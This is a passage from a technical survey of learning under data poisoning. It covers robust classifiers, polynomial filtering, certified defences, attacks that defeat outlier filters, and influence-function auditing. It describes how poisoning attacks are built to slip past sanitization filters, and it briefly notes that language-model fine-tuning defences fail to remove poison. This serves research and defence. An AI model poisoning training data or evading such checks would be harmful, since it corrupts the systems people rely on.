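If 60% of the mixture votes for spam, m is 0.2 and g must lie between 0.33 and 0.5, so the classifier should output "spam" with a probability between 67% and 75%. Following one rule drawn at random would give 60%, which is too low, and following the majority of the whole mixture would give 100%, which is too high. Blanc's classifier follows the majority of seven randomly drawn rules with probability 16/19 and otherwise follows a single random rule, which gives 69%. With fewer than seven votes, the probability of outputting "spam" does not change steeply enough around an even split.

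The minimax theorem guarantees only that a good classifier exists. To find one, the algorithm keeps a mixture of rules, builds the classifier from it, and searches for the candidate with the largest loss. That search is an ERM problem with weighted examples. If this loss exceeds ε, the algorithm moves some weight to that candidate and repeats. The procedure is a form of the Frank–Wolfe method from convex optimization, as ChatGPT-5 pointed out to Blanc. It stops after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε. For a linear classifier with d features, it needs on the order of d/ε² examples.

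Voting is essential here. Suppose there are 20 equally common kinds of mail, each candidate rule marks exactly one kind as spam, and the attacker relabels the one true spam kind as legitimate, so the sample contains no mail labeled spam. Unless a single candidate happens to mark the right kind, it misclassifies two kinds, or 10% of the mail. Choosing a candidate at random can still misclassify 9.5% on average. A majority vote of several different candidates marks nothing as spam, so it misclassifies only the true spam kind, or 5% of the mail.

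ERM is the best fixed-label method against all of these attackers, but no single randomized method is best against all of them. Suppose one kind of message makes up 6% of the sample, with 4% of the sample being copies labelled "spam" and 2% copies labelled "legitimate". If a malicious attacker with η = 0.02 produced the minority labels, the optimal guarantee requires the classifier to output "spam" at least 75% of the time. If a label-only attacker with η = 0.04 produced the majority labels, the classifier must output "spam" at most 67% of the time. No classifier can do both, so the defender must choose which attacker to plan for, or use the malicious-noise method, which is within 3η/2 against all of them.

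When only the labels are corrupted, the requirement is multiaccuracy, a condition that researchers on algorithmic fairness had already named. It bounds the average of c(x)(y − h(x)) for every candidate c. In fairness work, the candidates represent groups of people, and the condition keeps predictions from being too high or too low on average for any group. Fairness methods can therefore produce robust classifiers, though Blanc's direct method can need less data.

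### Polynomial regression and the one bad point

All of this relies on a routine that finds the best-fitting rule, which is NP-hard in the worst case for linear classifiers. In 2008 Adam Kalai, Adam Klivans and colleagues described a method that avoids this difficulty when labels are corrupted. It approximates the unknown rule by a low-degree polynomial p, chosen to minimize the average of |y − p(x)|, which is a convex problem. It then labels a message according to whether p(x) is above or below a threshold.

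Flipping a label changes |y − p(x)| by at most 2, so a small share of flipped labels does limited harm, but changing the inputs can do far more. Suppose a message is spam when a feature x is positive, and clean values of x are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The polynomial (3x − x³)/2 roughly approximates this rule, with an average error of about 0.4. At x = 100, its value is about −500,000. A single corrupted message there raises the average loss over 10,000 messages by about 50, so the regression will choose a different polynomial that fits that message better but the clean data worse. Discarding extreme values of each feature is not enough, because a point can have ordinary values in every feature and still give some polynomial an enormous value.

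Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, repaired this with a filter. Let p* be a polynomial that approximates the true rule. The rule's values are always 1 or −1, so p*(x)² − 1 is close to zero on average over clean data. If the same holds for the training data, few of the points that remain can have a very large p*(x). The learner does not know p*, so the filter enforces the condition for every low-degree polynomial whose average absolute value is small on clean data:

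1. Collect a reference sample of clean, unlabelled messages. List the constraints that describe all polynomials of the chosen degree with a small average absolute value and a bounded average square on this sample.
2. Delete any training message at which one of these polynomials exceeds a fixed cap.
3. Find the polynomial in the family with the largest average over the remaining training messages. If that average is small enough, stop.
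4. Otherwise, find a threshold beyond which the polynomial's absolute value puts more than twice as large a share of the training data as of the reference sample. Delete everything beyond it and go back to step 3.

Such a threshold must exist, because the polynomial's average would already be small if the training data had no excess beyond any threshold. The covariance filter is similar but tests only variance. Here too, the algorithm uses the measure as a test.

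The rule in step 4 ensures that at least half of the messages it deletes are hostile, so filtering adds nothing to the 2η. Suppose the filter removes 300 of the 500 hostile messages and leaves 200. It then removes at most about 300 honest ones. The regression makes at most about 200 mistakes on the remaining messages, because the good polynomial makes almost none on honest messages and each hostile one adds about one on average. The classifier may also be wrong about the 300 honest messages that the filter deleted and the 500 that the attacker replaced. The total is at most about 200 + 300 + 500 = 1,000, which is 2η, however many of the hostile messages the filter removes.

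Before this, many theorists believed that low-degree approximation protected only against bad labels. For intersections of k linear classifiers, where a message must pass k separate tests, the best earlier method with an error proportional to η guaranteed 4η + ε. Its running time was d raised to a power that grew as k⁶. The 2025 method guarantees 2η + ε, and its exponent grows only as log k. However, its running time increases faster as ε shrinks, with 1/ε⁸ in the exponent instead of 1/ε⁴.

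### When hostile examples outnumber honest ones

The same filter gives a guarantee for what Klivans and colleagues call heavy contamination, where the attacker may add any number of examples but remove none. Suppose the company has 10,000 honest messages and the attacker adds 20,000. If the best candidate rule mislabels 300 of the 30,000, the learner's error is at most 300/10,000, or 3%, plus ε. The bound counts all 300 mistakes as if they were on honest messages, because nobody can tell which ones are. For any non-trivial class of rules, no learner can guarantee an error below half this bound.

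Unlike list-decodable learning, this produces a single classifier, but the guarantee is useful only if some rule fits nearly all of the data, including the hostile messages. If an attacker gives random labels to 20,000 ordinary-looking messages, even the best rule will disagree with about 10,000 of those labels, and the error bound becomes 100%. The guarantee therefore protects mainly against large numbers of strange inputs with plausible labels.

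The filter also has to be much more selective, or it would delete too many of the honest examples, which are in the minority. This requires a stronger kind of approximation that uses two polynomials, one that never falls below the true rule and one that never rises above it. With as many hostile examples as honest ones and ε = 0.1, the exponent for k linear tests rises from order log k to order k⁶. For monotone rules, where adding a feature can change the verdict in only one direction, any learner needs exponentially many examples.

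### The corruption certificate as the objective

Blanc's method for a known distribution reaches an error of η + ε under nasty noise. But it searches through mixtures of majority votes, and no one knew how to do that search efficiently, even with a perfect ERM routine. In September 2026, Klivans and colleagues replaced the search with repeated ordinary training runs.

The loop relies on the corruption certificate, which estimates how much tampering each candidate rule c would imply. Counting the labels that contradict c is not enough. Suppose the attacker replaces all 500 invoices with correctly labelled copies of a newsletter. A rule that blocks invoices and a rule that accepts them now both fit the data perfectly, and the count would be zero for both. But newsletters have gone from 5% of the mail to 10%, which also required corruption. The certificate therefore adds a detector f, which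 marks some messages:

η(c, f) = (share of training messages where c contradicts the label or f marks the message) − (share of clean mail that f marks).

A detector that marks newsletters gives both rules a value of 10% − 5% = 5%. The certificate for c is the largest value c gets from any detector in a limited family.

This estimate stays low for the true rule. On an uncorrupted sample, the true rule contradicts no labels, so the two shares are equal apart from sampling error. Changing one of the n messages can raise the first share by at most 1/n, so if the attacker changes a share η of the messages, the true rule's certificate is at most about η, whatever detector the algorithm uses.

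The objective is to make the following as small as possible:

L(h) = largest value over all c of [error of h measured against c − certificate of c].

In the earlier attack that left one mislabelled invoice, the certificate is about 5% for all four ways of labelling newsletters and invoices. The only way to stay within 5% of all four is to give both kinds of message a probability of one half. Newsletters and invoices together make up 10% of clean mail, so the error is 5%, compared with 7.5% for the learner that trusted the single invoice.

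Here the algorithm's objective includes the certificate, and when L is small, the certificate bounds the classifier's error. The bound covers only average error, so guarantees for single predictions need other methods.

The loop that minimizes L works as follows:

1. Start with a mixture that contains a single arbitrary rule.
2. Build a classifier from the current mixture by taking the majority vote of 64/ε² rules drawn from it. Build a detector from the same mixture.
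3. Give each candidate a score equal to the classifier's error measured against it, minus its certificate under this detector.
4. Use one ERM call to find a candidate with a high total score over all rounds so far, with a penalty that keeps the mixture from moving too fast. Shift some weight to that candidate and go back to step 2.
5. After the last round, return a classifier that picks one of the rounds at random and uses its vote.

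By a lemma of Blanc's, the average score over each round's mixture is at most about ε. Step 4 is an online optimization method with a "no-regret" guarantee, which means that over many rounds no fixed candidate can have a much higher average score than the changing mixtures. So every fixed candidate, including the true rule, has an average score near or below zero. The classifier's error against the true rule therefore exceeds the true rule's certificate by at most about ε, so it is at most η + ε. Unlike Sever in its experiments, the algorithm never uses the value of η.

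The number of rounds is polynomial but very large. Klivans and colleagues set it at (300/ε)⁴, which is about 8 × 10¹⁷ ERM calls for an excess error of one percentage point. Blanc's method for malicious noise needs tens of thousands of calls at the same accuracy. These constants come from proofs and may be far too pessimistic, but even a billionfold reduction in the first figure would leave hundreds of millions of training runs.

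### Running times for linear classifiers

The theorem above assumes an ERM routine. Klivans and colleagues also give a version that does not need one. It optimizes a polynomial's coefficients by gradient steps and filters the training data again in every round. Filtering only once, at the start, does not bound the certificate tightly enough, so each round weights the test according to the current detector. The filter can be applied repeatedly because, apart from a small initial loss, it removes no more honest messages than hostile ones over all rounds. The human authors had the idea of weighting the filter, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the proof.

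For a single halfspace (a linear classifier), this gives the first efficient algorithm with error η + ε under nasty noise when the clean inputs follow a standard normal distribution or are independent, evenly balanced bits. The running time is about d^(1/ε²), where d is the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. "Efficient" here means polynomial in d for a fixed ε. At ε = 0.1, the exponent is around 100, so doubling d multiplies the bound on the running time by about 10³⁰. For intersections of k halfspaces, the exponent is of order log(k)/ε², down from log(k)/ε⁸ the year before.

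A much smaller exponent is unlikely. In *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) note that even for label noise on balanced bits, an exponent noticeably below 1/ε² would give a faster algorithm for learning parities with noise, a problem for which researchers have long failed to find fast algorithms.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues' own algorithm runs in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε, in exchange for a larger error. The hypercube in the title is the set of all lists of d bits, such as records of which words a message contains. Earlier fast methods needed inputs that spread out smoothly on both sides of any boundary, and bits do not. If a rule depends on one word, for instance, every example lies at one of two distances from the boundary. The algorithm first finds the few features with the most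 influence on the label. It then treats the combined effect of the others as roughly normally distributed noise, which makes the main weights easier to fit. In case the rule depends on only a few features, the algorithm also fits those alone and keeps whichever version works.

The resulting error is η raised to a constant power, plus ε, even when the attacker corrupts both messages and labels. For label noise, the proof gives a power of 1/25, though the authors think they could improve it. At η = 0.05, the error bound is then about 89%, ignoring constant factors, which is worse than guessing. The bound falls below 50% only when η is less than about three in a hundred million. The result shows that the problem has no exponential barrier at this weaker level of accuracy, but it offers no protection at the contamination rates in the spam experiments.

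### What the defender has to supply

To get from 3η/2 to η, the learner needs an unlabelled reference sample that the attacker has not touched. The ERM version requires on the order of d log(1/ε)/ε⁴ unlabelled examples. For a spam filter with 10,000 features and ε = 0.01, that is about five trillion messages, ignoring constants, plus 100 million labelled ones. Using unlabelled mail is sensible in principle because it is much cheaper than labelled mail, but a company's mail comes from strangers, and it is hard to see how the company could be sure that a large sample contained nothing from the attacker. The sample must also represent the mail that the filter will handle later, which is difficult when spam keeps changing.

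The methods based on polynomials also require clean data to come from a distribution under which low-degree polynomials rarely take values far above their average. Normal data, other log-concave data and independent bits all qualify, but words in real messages are not independent. Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable, because theorists believe that learning halfspaces with corrupted labels is intractable if the inputs can follow any distribution.

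Blanc's method for malicious noise avoids both requirements. It needs only the contaminated sample and a good training routine. At η = 0.05, it guarantees 7.5% error against nasty noise, compared with 10% for plain ERM. However, the proof requires the routine to find a nearly best rule in every round, and practical routines are not guaranteed to find the best one.

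## Upper bounds on the damage after outlier removal, 2017 to 2018

A common defence in practice, which security researchers call data sanitization, is to delete training examples that look unusual and train an ordinary classifier on the rest. This is much simpler than the algorithms with proven error limits. Its designers usually tested it only against attacks they already knew. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) instead asked how much damage any attack could do to such a defence on a given data set.

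The attacker sees the n clean training examples, knows the defender's algorithm, and adds ηn examples, but can't change or delete existing ones. Because η is relative to the clean data, 30% contamination in the experiments means that the added examples make up 23% of the whole training set.

### The bound

The classifier is a support vector machine, which minimizes the hinge loss. For an example with features x and label y (1 or −1), a model with weights θ has the loss

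ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y θ·x).

The loss is zero if the model is right by a large enough margin and at least 1 if it is wrong, so the average loss is never below the error rate. The loss has no upper limit.

Let F be the set of all examples that the filter would let through. After training, the average loss on clean data is at most

min over θ of [average clean loss of θ + η × largest loss of θ on any example in F].

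Losses are never negative, so the trained model's clean loss is at most its total loss on the clean and hostile examples. Training minimizes that total, so no model θ has a smaller total. For any θ, the surviving hostile examples can add at most η times the worst loss in F. Every θ therefore gives a valid bound, and the defender can take the smallest.

Suppose each message has one feature x, which equals 1 for all honest spam and −1 for all honest legitimate mail. The outlier filter keeps any message with x between −R and R. With η = 0.03 and R = 3, the best choice is θ = 1. The clean loss is then zero and the worst surviving message has a loss of 4, so the bound is 0.12. This guarantees that no attack can push the error above 12%, although no attack can actually cause any errors in this example. The whole 0.12 is loss on the hostile messages, which the bound includes as if it might fall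 on honest ones.

With R = 40, the attacker can put all the hostile messages at x = 40 with the label "legitimate". They pull on θ with a force of 0.03 × 40 = 1.2, while all the honest mail pulls against them with a force of 1, so the trained model gets every honest message wrong. The bound is 1.03, which rules out nothing. The filter must therefore keep F small enough that a few examples can't outweigh the rest.

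### One procedure, two answers

To find the best θ, Steinhardt and colleagues treat the problem as a repeated game:

1. Start with any model.
2. Find the example in F on which the current model has the largest loss.
3. Record the model's clean loss plus η times that largest loss. This is a valid upper bound.
4. Adjust the model slightly to reduce the clean loss and the loss on that example. Return to step 2, for ηn rounds in total.

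The smallest recorded value is the upper bound. The ηn examples found during the procedure form a candidate attack, and training on them shows how much total loss an attacker can actually cause.

The recorded values are the losses of a model that keeps changing, while training on the finished attack finds the best single model for all the rounds. The gap between the two figures is at most the average "regret" of the online-learning method, which for a convex loss shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. If the gap is small, the defender knows that no attack can do much better and that no upper bound on the total loss can be much lower.

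Inferring errors on new data from this training loss requires two assumptions. First, there must be enough data for training and test loss to agree, which regularization (a penalty on large weights) helps to ensure. Second, deleting honest outliers must have little effect on the model, because the loss is calculated as if all the clean data were kept. The second assumption matters because the filters that Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate have their cut-offs at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter deletes about 30% of it.

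### Filters that the attacker can move

The experiments combined two filters. One removes examples too far from the mean of their class. The other does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class means. In the first set of experiments, both filters used the true class means. No real defender knows these, but if this "oracle" defense fails, a real filter is unlikely to work.

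Steinhardt and colleagues tested attacks on two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones and sevens) and Dogfish (pictures of dogs and fish). With 30% contamination, no attack they tried pushed the test error above 4% on either, and the certified limits were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. IMDB, a collection of 25,000 reviews labelled by sentiment, was much more vulnerable, and only 3% contamination raised its error from 12% to 23%, despite the oracle. The upper bound for text was also far above the damage from the best attack, partly because it allows fractional word counts, which real documents can't have, so the true worst case for IMDB could be well above 23%.

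A real defender has to estimate the class means from the contaminated data, so the attacker can also target these estimates. Hostile examples can shift the means and so rotate the line that the second filter measures points along, which lets through points that the original filter would have rejected. With 30% contamination, the error rose from about 1% on each dataset to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish. With 5% or less, both tasks were still safe according to the bounds. In this setting, the procedure no longer guarantees an attack that matches the bound, because the set of permitted points depends on the attack itself.

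A defender can get closer to a fixed filter by checking some examples by hand and comparing the rest with them. According to *SAGE* (2026), one such defence, De-Pois, assumes by default that 20% of the training data is verified. Few companies could verify that much of their mail, but De-Pois's reported accuracy falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share shrinks towards 0.5%.

### Why images resisted and text did not

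Steinhardt and colleagues attributed the difference to the number of irrelevant features. IMDB has 89,527 distinct words, most of which barely help predict whether a review is positive. Each irrelevant word gives the attacker more room inside F without moving the two classes further apart.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, turned this into measurements. They project the data onto the direction that the clean model uses to classify. Then they compare the distance between the class means with the spread within each class, and with the width of the region where the attacker may place points. Their results for support vector machines, with 3% contamination and no filter, were:

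| Data set | Clean error | Error added by the best attack | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline messages | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

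Low error on clean data is a poor guide to safety. Removing the borderline messages from Enron made the task almost error-free, and it stayed just as easy to attack. Adult has a high error rate to begin with, but an attacker can add little to it. (For this reason the last two columns use only examples that the clean model gets right.)

The measurements fit the 2017 bound. Suya and colleagues simplify the bound by plugging in the clean model, which gives that model's clean loss plus η times its loss at the full permitted width. Well-separated classes make the first term small, and a narrow permitted region makes the second small. The evidence is still a correlation across a handful of data sets, and Suya and colleagues say that the measurements can't be used to predict the actual increase in error.

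They do suggest that improving the features is a better use of effort than adding filters. Adding the two 2017 filters to Enron raised the last column from 0.01 to 0.11 but left the classes as poorly separated as before, and an attack could still push the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without filters. Suya and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to distinguish pictures of trucks and ships, using features from increasingly good neural networks. The damage fell steadily as the features improved, with a correlation of −0.98 between the added error and each measurement. Better features help only if the attacker has not also poisoned the data used to learn them.

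### Five filters fail at 3%

The 2017 results left open the possibility that fitted filters work when contamination is low. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters against attacks designed to get past all of them. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, and the attacker could add at most 3% poisoned data.

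| Filter | What it removes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Examples far from their class mean | Leaves plenty of harmful positions within the permitted distance |
| Slab | Examples far out along the line between the class means | Ignores every other direction |
| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | The model learns to fit a large enough group |
| Main directions | Examples far outside the few directions that explain most of the data | A group can become one of those directions |
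| Nearest neighbours | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Members of a group are each other's neighbours |

With any of the five filters, attacks on the text data raised the error from 3% to about 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. One attack raised the Enron error to 13% with only 1% contamination. The error again rose less on the image tasks, from 1% to 8% on Dogfish and barely at all on MNIST-1-7. Without the distance filter, an attacker could change the model arbitrarily, but the nearest-neighbour and main-directions filters added almost no protection.

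An increase of 21 points from 3% contamination is far above the η/(1 − η) limit for ERM, which would be 3.1 points here. As Koh and colleagues point out, that limit applies only to learners that directly minimize the number of mistakes. Support vector machines instead minimize the hinge loss, which is computationally easy, but under which one badly misclassified example can count as much as many ordinary ones. Most of the damage therefore comes from using the hinge loss, not from the attacker's share of the data.

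The attacker in these experiments had big advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data and the test set. Some of the attacker's success also depended on knowing the defender's exact training method. When the defender used a different loss function or made only one pass over the data, the loss filter prevented much of the damage, but the other filters did not improve in the same way.

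With the distance filter in place, stronger regularization generally led to higher error, even though regularization limits how much any one example can change the model. Koh and colleagues explain that a heavily regularized model can't fit both the hostile examples and the clean ones, so it fits the clean ones worse.

### Points that act together

Anomaly detectors are good at finding errors that arise independently, such as a faulty sensor reading, but an attacker's examples are not independent. Koh and colleagues proved that for a two-class support vector machine and a fixed, convex permitted set for each class, an attacker can do as much damage by placing all the hostile examples at two locations, one per class, as with any other arrangement. Concentrating the examples also makes each one look more normal to any filter that compares points with their neighbours.

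Stricter rules for single points don't solve this, for the same reason that trimming distant points fails when estimating a mean in many dimensions. Koh and colleagues are therefore sceptical of better outlier detectors, and argue that even a perfect model of the clean data can't stop an attacker from skewing the data's averages. The iterative filters of 2016 and the resilience condition from *Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) avoid the problem because they depend on many points jointly.

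Koh and colleagues recommend that designers test every defence against attackers who know about it. They also suggest replacing the hinge loss with a bounded one, though this makes training harder and might let an attacker steer the model towards a bad solution. They call provable security under a well-defined threat model "the gold standard" and consider Sever a promising start, but say someone should try to break it.

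Later results for filtering in general have been discouraging. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) found that Sever and two other robust methods failed in regression when the hostile points had to resemble clean ones. With enough such points, clean examples can have larger errors than hostile ones. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language-model defences that filter or rewrite the training data. None reliably removed the poison, although in most of their tests the attacker had produced the entire fine-tuning set.

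### Did the bound guide design?

Researchers mostly used the bound to evaluate existing defences. Steinhardt and colleagues intended it for assessing defences at the design stage, because computing it requires the clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have. It could have helped them choose a filter's cut-offs, but they set these by percentile and did not search for the values with the lowest bound. A defender under attack also can't train a model by minimizing the bound, although that model would be robust by construction, because the formula includes the loss on the clean data. The method that built most directly on the 2017 procedure was one of the 2018 attacks.

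A later certificate did choose settings. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, studied a model that learns from one example at a time. Each example is hostile with probability η, and the attacker sees the current model before choosing it. Bose and colleagues prove an upper bound on the long-run average loss, and then pick the settings that minimize

clean loss + κ × certificate,

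where κ sets how much robustness matters relative to ordinary accuracy. They get around the lack of clean data by computing both terms on related tasks. To choose the learning rate and regularization for telling ones from sevens, for example, they used other pairs of digits, such as fours and nines. At contamination rates of 1% to 5%, the attacks they tried always did less damage than the certificate allowed. In a further test on ratings of chatbot answers, settings with poor certificates also proved more vulnerable to real attacks.

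This seems to me the right use for such a bound, because intuition about regularization proved so misleading. So far it covers only estimating a mean and training linear classifiers. The 2017 bound is similarly limited because it requires a convex loss. Certificates for neural networks, such as *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), have to analyse the training process itself.

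## Influence functions for trained models: what they predict and where they fail, from 2017

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. They take less computation than certificates and work, at least roughly, for many more kinds of model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted Hampel's idea to modern machine learning, mainly to find the training examples most responsible for a given prediction. They also used the method to correct spam labels and to attack an image classifier.

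### The formula

Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss R(θ) over n examples. Now give one example z a small extra weight t. The minimum moves to θ̂ + Δ, where the gradient of R plus t times the gradient of z's own loss L is zero. The gradient of R was zero at θ̂, so close by it is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. Therefore HΔ + t∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and

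Δ ≈ −t H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

Deleting the example removes its weight of 1/n, so t = −1/n and the parameters move by about H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)/n. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the test loss estimates the change in the loss on a test example. The shift grows with the gradient of the deleted example's loss and shrinks as H, the curvature of the average training loss, increases. With a single parameter, the gradient divided by the curvature corresponds to Hampel's ψ divided by E[ψ′].

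Suppose a company fits a line y = θx to ten examples. Eight are honest, with x = 1 and y = 1, and an attacker has added two with x = 4 and y = −4. The honest examples alone give a slope of 1. Least squares on all ten gives

θ̂ = Σxy / Σx² = (8 − 32) / (8 + 32) = −0.6.

At x = 4 the line predicts −2.4, so each hostile example has a residual of −1.6 and a pull of 4 × −1.6 = −6.4. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 40/10 = 4, so the formula predicts that deleting one hostile example will raise the slope by 6.4/(10 × 4) = 0.16. Refitting without it raises the slope by 0.27, to −0.33. The formula underestimates the change because it removes the example's pull but keeps its x² term in H. That term is 16 of the 40 in Σx², so the true change is 6.4/24.

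### Computing it for large models

A model with a million parameters has a Hessian H with 10¹² entries, and inverting it would take about 10¹⁸ steps. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix, since they need only the product H⁻¹v, where v is the gradient of the test loss. Iterative methods can find this product because multiplying a single example's Hessian by a vector takes about as long as computing a gradient. Estimating each training example's influence then takes one gradient and one dot product.

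One such method starts with s = v and repeatedly replaces s with v + s − H_z s, where H_z is the Hessian of the loss on one training example, chosen at random at each step. On average, s stops changing only when Hs = v, which is the equation to be solved. For a model with 7,840 parameters trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, ten runs of 5,000 steps were enough, so the method used at most 50,000 of the images.

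For the logistic regression model, the predicted effects of deleting single images closely matched the results of retraining. For the support vector machine, the formula greatly overestimated the effects, because the hinge loss consists of two straight pieces and its second derivative gives no information about how close an example is to the bend. Replacing the bend with a smooth curve raised the correlation between predicted effects and retraining results to 0.95.

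Koh and Liang also flipped the labels on a random 10% of the messages in an Enron spam dataset and simulated a person checking suspicious messages by hand. Checking the messages with the most influence on their own predictions repaired the data faster than checking those with the largest loss. Random flips are a realistic model of careless labelling, but an attacker's errors would not be random.

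The same formula also gives the direction in which a small change to a training image would most increase the loss on a chosen test image. In a test with 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, changing one training image reversed the prediction for 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. Changing ten, or 0.6% of the training data, reversed all but one. Each test image had its own altered training set, and only the network's last layer was retrained. The alterations were smaller than the rounding in an ordinary 8-bit image file, so saving the images in that format would erase them. This makes the result better evidence of the model's sensitivity than of a practical attack.

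### The most influential 1%

The contamination rate η limits the share of the data that an adversary can corrupt, so a defender needs to know how a whole group of examples can affect the trained model. Koh and Liang left this as an open question. Economists had a similar concern about data missing by accident, and Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asked which small share of a study's observations would change its conclusion most if removed. Testing every group is impractical because a sample of 400 has about a billion groups of four, and checking them all at one second each would take 33 years.

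Their approximation computes every observation's influence on the quantity of interest, sorts the results, and adds up the largest ones. This takes little longer than the original analysis. Refitting once without those observations shows how much the conclusion actually changes. If the conclusion flips, the refit proves that it is fragile, even if the approximation is poor.

A study of small loans in Mexico covered about 16,500 households and estimated that access to credit lowered business profit by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40. The original estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the change of sign is not very surprising. But removing 15 households produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03.

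The Oregon Medicaid experiment is a harder case to dismiss. It found that health insurance raised the share of people who did not describe their health as poor by 9.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8. Removing 155 people, or 0.66% of the sample, made the estimate slightly negative, and removing 219 made it significantly negative.

Ordinary standard errors don't measure this sensitivity. Let σ be the standard error multiplied by √n. If the influences follow a bell curve, removing the worst 1% of the data shifts the estimate by about 0.027σ, because deleting the top 1% of a bell curve lowers its mean by about 0.027 standard deviations. For any distribution of influences, the linear approximation to this shift is at most √(0.01 × 0.99)σ ≈ 0.1σ. An estimate is statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96σ/√n, which is 0.013σ for 23,000 people. In the bell-curve case, an effect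 between 0.013σ and 0.027σ is therefore significant, but deleting 1% of the data can eliminate it. Collecting more data lowers the significance threshold but does not reduce the shift caused by deleting 1% of the data, measured in units of σ.

### Examples that hide one another

Adding up influences assumes that each example has the same effect whether or not the others are present. In the ten-example regression, this goes badly wrong:

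| Examples deleted | Summed influences | Sum of exact single deletions | True rise in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hostile example | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Both hostile examples | 0.32 | 0.53 | 1.60 |

When only one hostile example is removed, the other still keeps the slope low, an effect statisticians call masking. Removing both eliminates their combined pull of 12.8 and leaves only the honest examples' 8 of the original 40 in Σx², so the slope rises by 12.8/8 = 1.6 and returns to 1. Both sums wrongly predict that it stays negative.

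The middle column shows the idea behind *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), which divides each example's influence by 1 − h, where h is the example's share of the resistance in its own direction, or 0.4 for each hostile example here. For models such as logistic regression, this barely increases the running time. The paper tests removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples from image, sound and email data sets, including Enron (4,137 messages, 3,294 features). Plain influence typically underestimated the effect of removal, while the rescaled version was close to the actual effect in nearly every case.

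In 2019, Koh and others found that summed influences were usually too small but still ranked groups in roughly the right order. The correction also explains this result, if most examples need about the same correction. When the corrections differ, the ranking can also be wrong, as it was for a classifier of cats and dogs.

Rubinstein and Hopkins' theory requires different examples to pull the model in nearly unrelated directions, which is reasonable for clean data with many features, but an attacker can violate this condition. The strongest attacks on support vector machines place all their points at two locations, one for each class, and copies of the same point mask one another as much as possible. In a test with a single mislabelled image, rescaled influence estimated the damage much better than plain influence did, but there were no other bad points to mask that image's effect. Rubinstein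 and Hopkins say they do not expect the method to be a secure general defence.

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) shows that refitting does not always correct an estimate made by summing influences. Its simplest example has 1,000 points with a slope of about −1 and one point a million units out in both directions, which brings the fitted slope to nearly 1. The line passes almost exactly through the distant point, so that point's residual and estimated influence are tiny. The plain method therefore removes an ordinary point, and the slope stays positive.

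In another example, ten of 1,010 points form a distant cluster. The slope is 0.52 with the cluster and −0.99 without it. Whether points are ranked by plain influence or by the exact effect of deleting each point alone, the top ten are a mixture of cluster points and ordinary ones. Removing the top ten under either ranking leaves the slope positive.

A greedy search did better. It removes the most influential point, refits, recomputes all the influences, and repeats. In the ten-example regression, removing the first hostile example ends the masking, and deleting the second then raises the slope by 1.33. When the effect of each single deletion was computed exactly, the greedy search was the only method that passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests. They looked for failures in realistic data and found none, but they constructed artificial data sets on which the search fails. Those failures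 matter to a defender because an attacker chooses where the points go.

### Proving that no small set exists

When a search finds 100 observations whose removal reverses a conclusion, the true minimum is at most 100 but could be as low as ten. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, found published studies that had treated the result of the influence method as a minimum. One, on incarceration in the American South after Jim Crow, reported that overturning its result would require removing at least 19% of the data. Freund and Hopkins overturned it by removing less than 6%. For a study of democracy and economic growth, they reduced a reported 5% to about 3%.

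A lower bound on the minimum requires a proof that covers every possible group. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, gave the first practical ones for regressions with very few features. They let an observation keep a fractional weight, so the question becomes how little total weight one must remove to make a chosen coefficient zero. Least squares fits coefficients β when

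Σ wᵢxᵢ(xᵢ·β − yᵢ) = 0,

where wᵢ is the weight of observation i. If β is fixed, this is linear in the weights, and a standard linear program finds the answer quickly. The difficulty is that β is unknown, so the algorithm tries a fine grid of possibilities, and the size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of features d.

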